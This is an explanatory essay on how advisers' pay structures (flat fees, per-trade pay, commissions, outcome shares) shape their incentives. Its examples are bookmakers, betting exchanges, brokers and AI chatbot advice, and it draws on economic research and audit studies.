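# Advisers paid whatever the outcome: bookmakers, brokers and AI advice platforms

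## How an adviser's pay can depend on the client's result

Most people who sell advice earn the same whether it turns out well or badly. A doctor charges for the consultation and a broker for the trade. Many people now ask AI chatbots about money, health and purchases, and the companies that run them collect subscriptions and advertising fees on much the same terms. Suppose someone with $10,000 in a savings account asks a chatbot whether to move it into an investment fund. The chatbot recommends the fund, the person invests, and a year later they have $800 less than the savings account would have held. The shortfall does not change the income of the company that runs the chatbot.

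In June 2026, The Harris Poll surveyed 2,003 American adults for the personal finance site NerdWallet, and 26% had asked a chatbot about their finances, as El Issa reports in *Data*. Of those who had acted on an answer, 39% thought it had helped them financially, 29% thought it had hurt, and the rest saw no effect. These shares are rough because they come from only about 130 people judging their own results. Gallup found that 18% of Americans who had looked for financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. Only 3% of all American adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money, according to Kemp in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*.

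### One formula, four contracts

An adviser's income can be written as a sum of four parts:

income = F + v·N + k·S + s·R

F is a fixed fee. N is the number of interactions, which may be questions, trades, bets or tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use), and v is what the adviser earns on each one, called volume pay. S is 1 if the client picks an option that somebody pays the adviser to promote, and 0 if not. The size of that payment, called steering pay, is k. R is the client's result in dollars, compared with leaving the money in the savings account. The outcome stake, s, is the change in the adviser's income for each dollar the client gains or loses. If s is zero, the adviser is outcome-indifferent (bookmakers are the popular example). If s is negative, the adviser profits when the client loses.

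The table applies the formula to the $10,000, with invented prices.

| Contract | Client stays in savings | Client moves and gains $800 | Client moves and loses $800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $240 a year (F = 240) | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| $10 per trade (v = 10) | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| 3% commission on the sponsored fund (k = 300) | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| 10% share of the result (s = 0.10) | $0 | $80 | −$80 |

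The last two columns differ only under the 10% share, so the outcome stake, s, is zero in the other three contracts. A zero s doesn't determine v or k, though, and these three contracts give the adviser different incentives. An adviser paid $10 a trade gains if the client moves the money and keeps moving it, since a switch every month brings in $120 a year. An adviser on commission gains nothing from repeated switching but earns $300 if the client chooses one particular fund. Only the flat-fee adviser earns the same whatever the answer.

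One contract can also combine parts that give the adviser opposing incentives, and the stake in the client's result can be too small to change the advice. If the commission seller had a 10% share of the client's result as well, the client would have to lose $3,000, nearly a third of the savings, before the adviser's share of the loss cancelled the commission.

Every adviser has some stake in the client's result, because clients who lose money are more likely to leave. The formula can roughly estimate this stake. If an $800 loss makes a subscriber ten percentage points more likely to cancel a $240 plan, the provider expects to lose $24 of next year's income, or three cents for each dollar the client loses. But this stake depends on the client blaming the adviser for the loss, and being right to do so.

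### Advice that the client cannot judge

Buyers of many services cannot judge their quality even after receiving them. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term credence goods for such services in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed a new engine or only some oil. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, reduce the problem to a customer with a minor or major fault and an expert who supplies a cheap or expensive treatment. The customer goes away satisfied in three of the four combinations. Only a customer who had the major fault and got the cheap treatment, which economists call undertreatment, finds out what happened. Overtreatment is expensive work on a minor fault, and overcharging is billing for expensive work that the expert never did.

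Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) count financial advisers among the sellers of credence goods. Investment advice is in one way harder to judge than a repair, because a client can lose $800 on sound advice through bad luck or make money on bad advice through good luck. In the NerdWallet survey, 49% of Americans did not feel confident that they could tell whether a chatbot's financial advice was accurate.

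Some evidence suggests that this ignorance leads buyers to get services they don't need. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, cite a 1993 study of the Swiss canton of Ticino in which the general population had a third more operations on average than doctors and their relatives. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in more than medical knowledge, so unnecessary surgery may not explain the whole gap.

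### The case for an indifferent adviser

An adviser who earns the same whatever they recommend appeals to clients who cannot check the advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer formalize this idea. An expert has no reason to prefer one diagnosis to the other only if both treatments carry the same markup. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), a study of AI agents in this kind of market, the cheap treatment costs the expert 2, the expensive one costs 6, and a client whose problem remains unsolved still has to pay. If the expert charges 3 and 7, the profit is 1 either way. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) predicts these same prices where clients can verify which treatment they received. If the expert raises the price of the expensive treatment to 9, the profit on it rises to 3, and the expert recommends it to everyone. If the expert instead raises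 the price of the cheap treatment to 5, everyone gets that one, including the clients it cannot help.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show that a market can arrive at equal markups without a regulator. Clients infer the expert's incentives from the posted prices and avoid anyone who would profit from misleading them. This works only if clients are alike, can verify the treatment, and are in effect tied to the expert once the diagnosis is made. Possible real cases mentioned in the article are garages that charge a uniform hourly rate, and travel agents and insurance brokers whose margins are similar across products.

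The weak point is that an indifferent expert has no more reason to tell the truth than to lie. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume honesty in that case. They acknowledge that without this assumption other outcomes are possible, including ones in which clients expect experts with equal markups to mistreat them on purpose. They defend the assumption by arguing that a slight feeling of guilt would be enough to make the expert honest. That seems reasonable for a mechanic, but an AI model would need something in its training to have the same effect.

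*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory in a market experiment with 936 participants. In theory, either of two rules should be enough for an efficient market: verifiability, under which sellers can charge only for the treatment they provide, or liability, under which they must provide one that solves the problem. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference, but verifiability made a minor one at best. Without liability, sellers often provided too little treatment, even when they had to compete for customers. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before changed little, so the fear of losing subscribers may not keep an adviser honest. Because sellers set their own prices, the experiment does not isolate how a seller who earns the same from either treatment would behave. It does suggest that markets alone will not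 reliably produce sellers who are both indifferent and honest.

### The case against

Indifference also removes a reason to take care. Suppose that checking the fund's charges and the client's debts would cost the adviser $5 in time or computing, and would leave the client $200 better off on average. An adviser with no outcome stake spends the $5 and gets nothing back. With a 10% share of the result the adviser gets $20 back, and the check is worth making. In general, extra care pays the adviser only if

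s > cost of the care ÷ benefit to the client,

which here means a stake above 2.5%. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard: the temptation to take less care when someone else bears the cost and cannot see the effort. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a client who could watch the adviser work could pay for the checking directly and would not need to share the result.

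Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave hidden effort out of their model. They say in a footnote that they consider it no less important, only less specific to credence goods. In their market the honest expert always knows the diagnosis. The arguments for and against indifference can therefore both be right, because equal markups remove the expert's reason to favour one answer but do nothing to make the expert look for the correct one.

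Paying an adviser by result discourages only the misconduct that affects the result as the contract defines it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a garage whose customer pays only if the car works afterwards but cannot see what the mechanic did. The mechanic has good reason to fix the car, but if a minor repair is enough, a dishonest one will do that and bill for a major one. In Chiu and Karni's model, customers also refuse to pay unless the service fixes the problem, and they differ in how burdensome they find getting a second opinion. Competing suppliers charge the same hourly price but have queues of different lengths, and no equilibrium is free of fraud.

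### How much an interested adviser can convey

When an adviser's pay favours one answer, the client loses information even if no lie ever succeeds. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved a result of this kind for advice that costs nothing to give and that the client cannot verify. Let ω be the share of the savings that the client ought to move, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The adviser knows ω and would like the client to move ω + b, where b is the bias that the adviser's pay creates. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the share the client moves and the share that side would prefer. The client knows about the bias and would discount any exact figure, so the adviser would inflate it further, and exact figures stop being credible. What the adviser can still convey is a rough range. The largest number of ranges that remains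 credible is

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Truthful AI Advisors* that biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 give 7, 4, 3 and 2 ranges respectively. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one range is left, so the advice carries no information.

With a bias of 0.12, the adviser would like the client to move $1,200 too much. The adviser can credibly tell the client only whether the right share is below or above 26%. The client then picks the middle of the range, 13% or 63%, and moves $1,300 or $6,300. The boundary is 26% because an adviser who sees exactly that value would like the client to move 38%, which is halfway between 13% and 63%, and so gains nothing by naming the wrong range. A client who ought to move $3,000 ends up moving $6,300. In a corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected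 errors in the original proof of these partitions, but the theorem still holds.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser already has the facts. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, points out that information usually takes effort or money to acquire, and models an adviser who acquires it before speaking. The adviser's care in gathering information then matters again, along with honesty in reporting it.

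### The company and the model

All these theories treat the adviser as one person, who collects the money and gives the advice. With a chatbot, the company that provides it collects the money, but the advice comes from a model and depends on what the model's training rewarded. A contract changes the company's incentives, and users notice a difference only if the company then trains the model differently or redesigns the product, for instance by changing the instructions that accompany each conversation or where a sponsored option appears. A provider could agree to take 10% of its clients' results, keep the same model and product, and give exactly the advice it gave before.

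Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how language models behave when a payoff is only described to them. They cast eight models as Crawford and Sobel's adviser, gave each one the true value, the bias and the payoff rule, and logged 39,569 calls. The models mostly announced the true value plus the bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full disclosure), the models' messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96, excluding one model that too often broke the required format, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 for the most informative equilibrium. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed the model's own payoff or honesty.

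The more capable models could produce the strategic answer when told how many ranges to use, but they did not do so unprompted. With that instruction, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. However, being vague would not have raised their payoff in this test, because the simulated receiver had learned to correct for the bias. The experiment is decent evidence that a payoff in a prompt does not by itself turn a model into a self-interested adviser, but it does not show how a model would behave after training on such a payoff.

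Providers know that they control this link. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave. In it, the company says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It also promises never to use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. These promises cover both training and deployment, but users have little means of checking them, so the provider's choice of objective is also something of a credence good.

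*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* includes markets in which human experts chose the objective that a language model then pursued on their behalf. Whether clients can see that choice appears to matter. *Three Ceilings* (2026) summarises the paper as finding that markets with an AI intermediary did better than human-only markets under transparency rules, but not under obfuscation.

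## Bookmakers and betting exchanges

Most bookmakers profit when a customer loses, and they often turn away customers who win. Many people believe instead that a bookmaker earns the same whoever wins. If that were true, bookmaking would show how a business with no stake in the outcome treats its customers, even though bookmakers sell bets rather than advice. Betting exchanges, which match customers with one another for a fee, come much closer to having no stake in who wins.

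### The balanced book

Whelan (2026), in *The Book Balancing Myth*, illustrates the belief with a tennis match. Customers stake $800 on Sabalenka and $200 on Raducanu, and the bookmaker decides to pay out $950 whoever wins. Decimal odds give the total payout for each dollar staked, so they are 950 ÷ 800 = 1.1875 on Sabalenka and 950 ÷ 200 = 4.75 on Raducanu. The bookmaker keeps $50 either way, so its outcome stake is zero.

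This is hard in practice because a customer who bets at 4.75 keeps those odds. If more money then comes in for Sabalenka, the bookmaker can only offer new customers worse odds on her and better odds on Raducanu, and hope the totals even out.

Whelan, an economist at University College Dublin, finds the balanced book in Wikipedia, in Google's AI summary and in decades of academic papers, and calls it completely wrong as an account of fixed-odds betting. In Whelan's account, bookmakers estimate how likely each result is and build in a profit margin:

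odds = (1 − m) ÷ p

Here p is the estimated probability that the bet wins and m is the margin. Suppose the bookmaker gives Sabalenka a 75% chance and wants a margin of 5%. The odds are then about 1.27 on Sabalenka and 3.80 on Raducanu. With the same $800 and $200 staked, the bookmaker loses $13 if Sabalenka wins and makes $240 if Raducanu does. The expected profit is still $50. The two methods give the same odds only if customers divide their money in proportion to the bookmaker's probabilities.

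A customer with $100 on Raducanu at 3.80 either wins $280, which the bookmaker pays, or loses $100, which the bookmaker keeps. Unless the bookmaker hedges the bet, its outcome stake on that bet is −1. Other customers' bets can outweigh this one in a single match. In the example, the bookmaker does better if Raducanu wins, because most of the money is on Sabalenka. Over many matches, though, the bookmaker earns from each customer what that customer loses.

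### What betting records show

Odds are public, but bookmakers rarely publish how much money they take on each side. *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002) instead uses data from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 National Football League season. The 285 entrants each paid $250 and picked five games a week against the point spread, a handicap that gives each side a roughly even chance. With a spread of three points, a bet on the favourite wins only if it wins the game by more than three.

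The 19,770 picks covered 242 games, and in the median game almost two-thirds of the picks were for one team. If entrants had picked by tossing coins, the split would have been 55–45 or closer in nearly two-thirds of games, but it was that close in only a fifth. The imbalance was predictable, so a bookmaker who wanted an even split could have reduced it. Favourites playing away from home attracted 68% of the picks in their games, yet those picks won only 47.8% of the time.

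Levitt explains why a bookmaker would leave such an imbalance alone. Let f be the share of the money on the favourite, p the probability that the favourite beats the spread, and c the commission on losing bets, usually 10%. The bookmaker's average profit per dollar bet is

(2 + c)(f + p − 2pf) − 1.

The bookmaker's expected gross profit is 5 cents for each dollar a bettor stands to win if the money is split evenly or the favourite beats the spread half the time. It rises to 6.1 cents if 63% of the money is on a favourite that beats the spread 48% of the time. By setting spreads slightly against the popular team, the bookmaker earns more than it would from a balanced book. Levitt puts the gain in gross profit at 23%, and calculates that a bookmaker with positions like these would have a losing season less than once in a hundred years.

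However, these were contest picks, and each counted the same. Large bettors outside the contest may have evened out the money bet on the two sides. Entrants also had some reason to choose unpopular teams, since most of the prize money went to whoever finished first.

Criminal cases provide better evidence on actual money. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003) studies six bookmakers of the 1990s, using records that came mostly from Brooklyn prosecutors. The largest took nearly $200 million in bets a year and often won or lost $100,000 in a day, on daily bets of about half a million. It never hedged by placing bets with other bookmakers. Even when it stood to lose $25,000 if a team won, it barely changed the odds for the next customer backing that team. In one of the five years for which Strumpf had figures, it lost about half a million dollars.

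Two of the smaller bookmakers did hedge, one of them roughly every other day, though neither covered every large imbalance. A hedge shifts the loss to someone else, so these two bookmakers' average outcome stake was between −1 and 0. Strumpf acknowledges that bookmakers who get arrested may take more risks than those who don't.

The imbalance was larger in German data. In *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?*, Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016) used one bookmaker's data on bets that a soccer match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. In an average match, over 80% of the money was on more, since cheering for goals is more fun than hoping for none. If both results are equally likely, the margin is 5% and customers stake $1,000, the odds are 1.90 on each side. With an 80–20 split, the bookmaker then loses $520 on a high-scoring match and makes $620 on a low-scoring one. The bookmaker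 did not shift its odds to attract money to the other side. It also did not offer worse odds on the popular bet, as Levitt's did, perhaps because customers could easily compare prices.

Legal bookmakers in New York State have to publish their weekly results. Whelan found that the margins of the three largest firms swung widely, whereas a balanced book would produce a steady margin, and that BetMGM lost money on its New York betting in one week of October 2024. In September 2025 the total revenue of the state's online bookmakers doubled in a week, from $28.3 million to $56.9 million, while the amount bet rose by about 1%, according to GamesHub's *Online Sports Betting Revenue In New York Jumps $28.5m In One Week*. In May 2026 customers bet 3.6% less than a year earlier, but revenue fell by 18%, as Edelstein (2026) reports in *New York Sports Betting Cools Off In May*. A gradual shift towards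 bets with lower margins might explain some of that annual drop, but hardly a doubling in one week.

Some bookmakers do try to balance their books. In *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues distinguish position-takers, such as Ladbrokes and William Hill, from book-balancers, such as Pinnacle and SBOBet. They compared SBOBet's odds with those of Ladbrokes at nine times in the last 24 hours before 2,132 soccer matches. SBOBet's odds had changed since the previous check 77% of the time, compared with 12% for Ladbrokes. Frequent changes don't prove that a bookmaker is balancing, since odds also move when news arrives, but Pinnacle states that it does not take positions. Whelan's verdict therefore doesn't seem to hold for the whole industry, though it fits the firms that most British and American customers use.

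### Turning away customers who win

A bookmaker with a stake of −1 can raise its profits by choosing its customers. Grant and colleagues recount a case that The Guardian reported in 2016. A new Bet365 customer deposited £30,000 and lost £23,000 of it on horse races in a day. The company emailed the same day to say it had raised the customer's maximum bet. The next day the customer won £47,000 with the remaining money, and Bet365 cut the maximum bet on racing to £1. The customer could still play the company's casino-style games, where the operator has a guaranteed margin.

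Britain's Gambling Commission has since measured how common such limits are, using data from the previous calendar year on 14.9 million active accounts, a majority of the market. Operators had restricted 643,779 of them, or 4.31%, according to *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*, by the regulator's chief executive, Rhodes (2025). Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. If both percentages apply to the full totals, operators restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of the rest.

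Bookmakers usually restrict an account by cutting its maximum bet to a fraction of what other customers can stake, and most of the cuts are severe. Among accounts with such a limit, 36% could stake only 1% to 9% of the normal maximum, and another 22% could stake less than 1%. About half of all restricted accounts were eventually closed.

Just over half of the restricted accounts were in loss, so operators do not simply exclude everyone who is ahead. Lifetime profit is a poor measure of skill, because a lucky customer can be ahead and a skilled one behind, and bookmakers care about how a customer will do in future. Rhodes cautions that the data cannot fully explain why operators impose restrictions. The figures count accounts, not people. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* reports that, in a survey of the newspaper's readers, nearly a third said a bookmaker had restricted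 at least one of their accounts within the past year. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey probably bet more seriously than most, and many have several accounts.

The practice is legal. Rhodes notes that gambling firms have no duty to serve everyone and that being a successful bettor is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law. But the regulator expects operators to tell customers, before they deposit money, how and why they might face restrictions.

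Pinnacle, by contrast, advertises that it welcomes winners. It says that its business depends on volume and that it needs skilled customers to make its odds more accurate. If its books balance, a skilled customer's winnings come from other customers, so Pinnacle has little reason to object. The difference between the two groups of bookmakers suggests that a bookmaker's stake in the outcome leads it to restrict winning customers, although the firms also differ in their margins and products.

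Restrictions may hurt even customers who are never restricted themselves. Levitt points out that skilled bettors limit how far a bookmaker can distort its odds. At the standard commission, anyone who wins more than 52.4% of bets makes a profit, so a badly wrong price should attract bets that lose the bookmaker money. A bookmaker that can identify and exclude skilled bettors reduces this risk. Grant and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, use this argument to explain how some bookmakers can afford to post inaccurate odds.

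Bookmakers can also charge predictable customers more. Strumpf found that the largest illegal bookmaker gave worse odds to people who always backed the same team. About a quarter of its customers were loyal to the New York Yankees, and Strumpf estimates that they were willing to pay an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet. The worse odds added little to the bookmaker's total profit because such bets were a small part of its business.

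### Exchanges that charge for the trade

A betting exchange doesn't take either side of a bet. Whelan (2026), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, explains how Betfair, the largest exchange, handled a match between Germany and Italy. If one customer stakes £1 on Italy at odds of 4.3, another has to put up £3.30 against Italy. Betfair holds the £4.30 until the match ends and pays it to the winner, minus a commission, typically 2% of the winnings. It collects 6.6 pence if Italy win and 2 pence if they don't. Betfair therefore earns a small amount whichever customer wins, and it can't lose money on the bet.

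Kalshi, an American prediction market, charges for the trade itself. Its customers buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and others take the opposite side. A price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of about 50%. Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, gives the fee as

fee = 0.07 × contracts × p × (1 − p),

where p is the price in dollars. For 100 contracts it works out as follows.

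| Price per contract | Cost of 100 contracts | Fee | Fee as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $10 | $0.63 | 6.3% |
| 50 cents | $50 | $1.75 | 3.5% |
| 90 cents | $90 | $0.63 | 0.7% |

As an exchange, Kalshi charges the same fee whether the customer wins or loses, so it has no stake in the outcome. Its income depends on trading volume, like that of a broker who charges commission on each trade. In 2023 Kalshi charged both sides of a trade. By 2025 the fee fell mainly on takers, who accept an offer already on the screen. Makers, who post the offers, paid only in some markets and often got rebates, as O'Boyle (2026) explains in *Kalshi Fee Revenue In 2025 Was $263.5 Million*.

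O'Boyle applied the formula to Kalshi's 2025 trading data and calculated $263.5 million in fees on $22.88 billion of volume, or a little under 1.2%. Sports accounted for 89% of the fees. A contract at 50 cents earns Kalshi nearly three times as much as one at 90 cents, so fees per contract are highest on evenly matched contests, which are common in sport.

### Whether indifference protects the customer

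An exchange with no stake in the result has no reason to exclude winning customers or offer worse odds on popular teams. It also doesn't need a bookmaker's margin to cover the risk of losing. New York's bookmakers kept 9.6% of the money bet in May 2026, while Kalshi's fee on an even contest is 3.5% of the customer's outlay. This comparison is rough because the bookmakers' figure includes bets on several results at once, which usually carry higher margins.

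But the exchange's indifference to the outcome cannot make its customers better off on average. Before fees, one trader's gain is another's loss, so after fees the traders as a group lose the amount of the fees. A company that does well can make all its shareholders richer, but a contract on a football game has no such return. The average trader would gain financially only by trading less, and an exchange that earns fees on each trade has no reason to recommend that. Some customers do get something else for their money, such as entertainment or insurance against an event that would hurt them.

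Some bettors also lose more than others. *Agreeing to Disagree* covers more than 200,000 soccer matches on Betfair. In bets made before or early in a match, makers roughly broke even and takers lost, most heavily when they backed unlikely results. Later in matches, even makers lost when they backed unlikely results. Kalshi shows a similar bias. Whelan's 2026 paper with Constantin Bürgi and Wanying Deng, which Whelan summarises in *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*, found that Kalshi's low-priced contracts produce big losses.

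Whelan's 2023 model shows how fees alone could contribute to this pattern. Suppose traders' estimates are right on average, a contract costs 50 cents and the exchange charges each side 1 cent. Only people who put the probability above 51% or below 49% expect a profit, so only they trade. Those with the most accurate estimates therefore stay out, and the rest pay fees to bet against each other's mistakes. The fee is also larger relative to the price of a cheap contract, so buyers have to overestimate their chances by a greater proportion before they trade.

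Kalshi may be less indifferent to whether customers win than its fee formula suggests, because its trading arm, Kalshi Trading, is a market maker, meaning it posts offers for other people to accept. When a customer buys 100 contracts at 50 cents from Kalshi Trading and wins, the customer gains $50 and Kalshi Trading loses $50. On that trade Kalshi as a whole has an outcome stake of −1, like a bookmaker, and the sum at risk is almost 29 times the $1.75 fee. If Kalshi Trading took the other side of a tenth of customers' bets and did not hedge, the average stake would be −0.1.

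The true share is unknown, as are the affiliate's results. O'Boyle reports that Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara described Kalshi Trading in November 2025 as "not profitable", without saying whether this referred to its trades alone or also to costs such as salaries. Kalshi Trading would have an interest in customers' losses either way, because even a market maker that loses money overall gains a dollar whenever the customer on the other side of an unhedged trade loses one.

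## Brokerage commissions

A stockbroker who charges a commission on each trade earns volume pay, much like a betting exchange. Many financial advisers charge clients nothing directly and instead take payments from the companies whose funds or insurance policies they sell. This is steering pay, which chatbot providers can also earn if advertisers pay them for purchases. Under both arrangements the outcome stake is close to zero, but a client can still lose money by trading too often or buying the wrong product.

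Canadian investment funds show how small an adviser's stake in the client's returns can be. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) describes a type of fund whose manager typically pays the adviser 5% of the purchase at the sale and 0.5% of the client's holding each year after that. On a $10,000 purchase, the adviser gets $500 at once and about $50 a year. If the holding loses $800 in value, the annual payment falls by $4, or half a cent for each dollar lost. Selling the client another $10,000 of the same type of fund earns the adviser a further $500.

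### The cost of frequent trading

Suppose a client has $50,000 divided equally among five stocks, and a broker charges $25 a trade. Replacing all five stocks takes five sales and five purchases, which cost $250 in commission. The client also loses money on the spread, the gap between the price at which traders will sell a stock and the lower price at which they will buy it. If the spread is 0.5%, replacing the portfolio costs another $250, which goes to those traders and not to the broker. The table uses an assumed return on the stocks of 8% in a year, or $4,000, before these costs.

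| Share of the portfolio replaced in a year | Commission to the broker | Cost of the spread | Client's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | $187.50 | $187.50 | $3,625 |
| All of it, four times | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| All of it, every month | $3,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |

The broker earns sixteen times as much from the monthly trader as from the client in the top row, and would earn the same commissions if the stocks had lost 8%. A broker whose client follows their recommendations can therefore gain from churning, which is trading an account to generate commissions rather than to benefit the client.

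Many clients trade too much without encouragement. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker, a firm that carries out customers' orders cheaply and gives little or no advice. The average household turned over 75% of its stocks a year (top row of the table). From 1991 to 1996 the market returned 17.9% a year, the average household 16.4% and the households that traded most 11.4%. At those rates, $50,000 would grow in six years to about $134,000 in the market, $124,000 for the average household and $96,000 for the most active traders.

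Because these customers mostly chose their own trades, the gap suggests that a broker paid by trading volume can profit from customers' mistakes without giving bad advice. It is not evidence of churning. Barber and Odean argue that overconfidence can explain the heavy trading. Bonaparte and Cooper (2010) dispute this in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, arguing that rational households could produce the same pattern. This matters for judging the broker, because a household that trades for a good reason gets something in return for the cost, and an honest adviser would not always discourage it.

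### What replaced the commission on trading apps

Many brokers have stopped charging customers a commission on stock trades. They still earn money from each trade through payment for order flow, as Cielak (2026) explains in *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading*. The broker sends a customer's order to a market maker, such as Citadel Securities or Virtu Financial, which pays the broker for it.

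In the formula, v is smaller and someone other than the client pays it. Suppose the broker in the example drops its $25 commission and receives $2 an order from a market maker. The client who replaces the portfolio every month places 120 orders a year, so the broker's income falls from $3,000 to $240. The client saves the commission but still loses $3,000 on the spread, if the spread stays the same. The broker now needs 12.5 times as many orders to earn the same income, and the client no longer sees a charge that might discourage trading.

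Brokers encourage more trading in several ways. Cielak describes an imaginary investor whose app, after Nvidia's shares fall 5%, urges her to buy before the opportunity disappears and shows a shrinking progress bar. Robinhood, the best-known trading app in the United States, used to display digital confetti when a customer traded. It had stopped by January 2024, when Massachusetts regulators ordered it not to use confetti, celebratory images tied to how often a customer trades, or features that mimic games of chance.

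Recent studies that Cielak cites suggest that such encouragement costs customers money. Barber, Odean and two co-authors found in 2022 that Robinhood's list of the day's "Top Movers" led to bursts of buying, and that poor returns tended to follow. In another study, trades prompted by social media returned 1.6% to 2.8% less than investors' other stock trades. A third found that unsophisticated investors often suffer double-digit percentage losses when they trade options around volatile events. All three findings concern customers' returns, so they don't show how far payment for order flow explains why apps have these features.

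Some trading platforms are closer to bookmakers than to brokers. Gregersen and Ørmen (2024), in *The platform behind the curtain*, examined the published terms and policies of eToro, which operates in more than 140 countries. eToro earns money from spreads and from fees for cryptocurrency trades, withdrawals and inactive accounts. It also sells contracts for difference, which pay the customer the change in an asset's price without the customer owning the asset. These contracts are legal in the European Union but illegal in the United States. eToro takes the other side of them, so its outcome stake on them is −1 unless it hedges. The documents establish that eToro has a conflict of interest but can't show whether it treats customers worse because of it.

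### How a commission shifts a recommendation

An adviser with steering pay usually has some reason not to recommend the paying product to everyone. The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani have built several models of this conflict. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers.

A client chooses between a sponsored fund and an alternative that pays the adviser nothing, and only one of them suits the client. After learning about the client, the adviser privately estimates the probability q that the sponsored fund is suitable. The adviser earns a commission k if the client buys the sponsored fund. If the client buys the wrong product, the adviser suffers a penalty w, which may be guilt, a fine or lost business. The client follows the adviser's recommendation.

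Recommending the sponsored fund is then worth k − (1 − q)w to the adviser on average, and recommending the alternative is worth −qw. The adviser recommends the sponsored fund when

q > ½ − k ÷ (2w).

With no commission, the threshold is 50%, and the adviser recommends the product more likely to suit each client. If the commission is $300 and w is $1,000, the threshold falls to 35%, so the adviser recommends the sponsored fund even to a client with only a 40% chance of being suited by it. Once the commission is as large as w, the threshold is zero and the adviser recommends the sponsored fund to everyone. If the alternative also pays a commission, k is the difference between the two payments, so equal commissions bring the threshold back to 50%. Equal markups have the same effect in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's market for repairs.

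If all values of q are equally likely, the $300 commission changes the recommendation for 15% of clients. It also makes a recommendation of the sponsored fund less informative to everyone who receives it. The share of these clients whom the fund suits falls from 75% without the commission to 67.5% with it, and would be only 50% at a threshold of zero. Clients who know about the commission can allow for this and may look for other advice, but those who don't know go on trusting the recommendation as if it were right 75% of the time.

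The adviser's outcome stake is part of w. Suppose the wrong product costs the client $1,000, and the adviser's only concern is losing three cents of future income for each dollar the client loses, as in the earlier subscription example. Then w is $30, and any commission above that leads the adviser to recommend the sponsored fund to everyone. For w to reach $1,000, the adviser would have to bear the client's entire loss, or expect guilt or penalties that feel as bad as losing that amount.

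*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) summarises a paper by Inderst and Ottaviani as showing that product makers may pay commissions to give advisers a reason to learn which products suit which clients. In another of their models, naive clients who ignore the effect of commissions get less suitable recommendations, but Inderst and Ottaviani do not conclude that commissions always lead to bad advice.

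### Audits of financial advisers

Most clients can't tell good financial advice from bad, so some researchers have sent trained auditors to pose as clients. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) did this in the United States for *The Market for Financial Advice*. Each auditor showed the adviser an existing portfolio. Some portfolios reflected a habit of chasing recent returns, which brings advisers business. Others ran against the advisers' financial interests, such as a portfolio of very cheap index funds, which copy the market.

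The advisers failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged auditors to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees because a manager picks the investments. They did so even when the auditor already had a well-diversified portfolio with low fees, so the recommended change would probably have left the client worse off.

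Anagol and colleagues studied a market where wrong advice is easier to identify. Indian life insurance agents sell term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life or endowment policies, which combine insurance with saving. For a 35-year-old man who wanted 500,000 rupees of cover, then about $10,000, one popular endowment policy cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years. Term insurance for the same amount cost 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years. A customer who bought the term policy and put the difference in government savings certificates would have had better cover every year, and after 25 years the savings alone would have been worth 50% more than the endowment policy.

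The agent, however, earns far more from the endowment policy. At one insurer, the highest first-year commission was 35% of the premium on policies with savings and 25% on term policies. At those rates, the agent in the example would earn about 8,815 rupees in the first year from the endowment policy and 692 from the term policy. Recommending the term policy would pay the agent more only if the customer were nearly thirteen times as likely to buy it as the endowment policy.

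In 60 pilot visits, the auditors asked for insurance and said they preferred to save at a bank. Agents recommended term insurance in only 9% of these visits. In the main experiment, auditors were randomly assigned to say they needed either affordable cover or help with saving. They also said they had heard good things about either term or whole life insurance. Agents advised 5% of those who said they needed affordable cover to buy only term insurance and 74% to buy only whole life.

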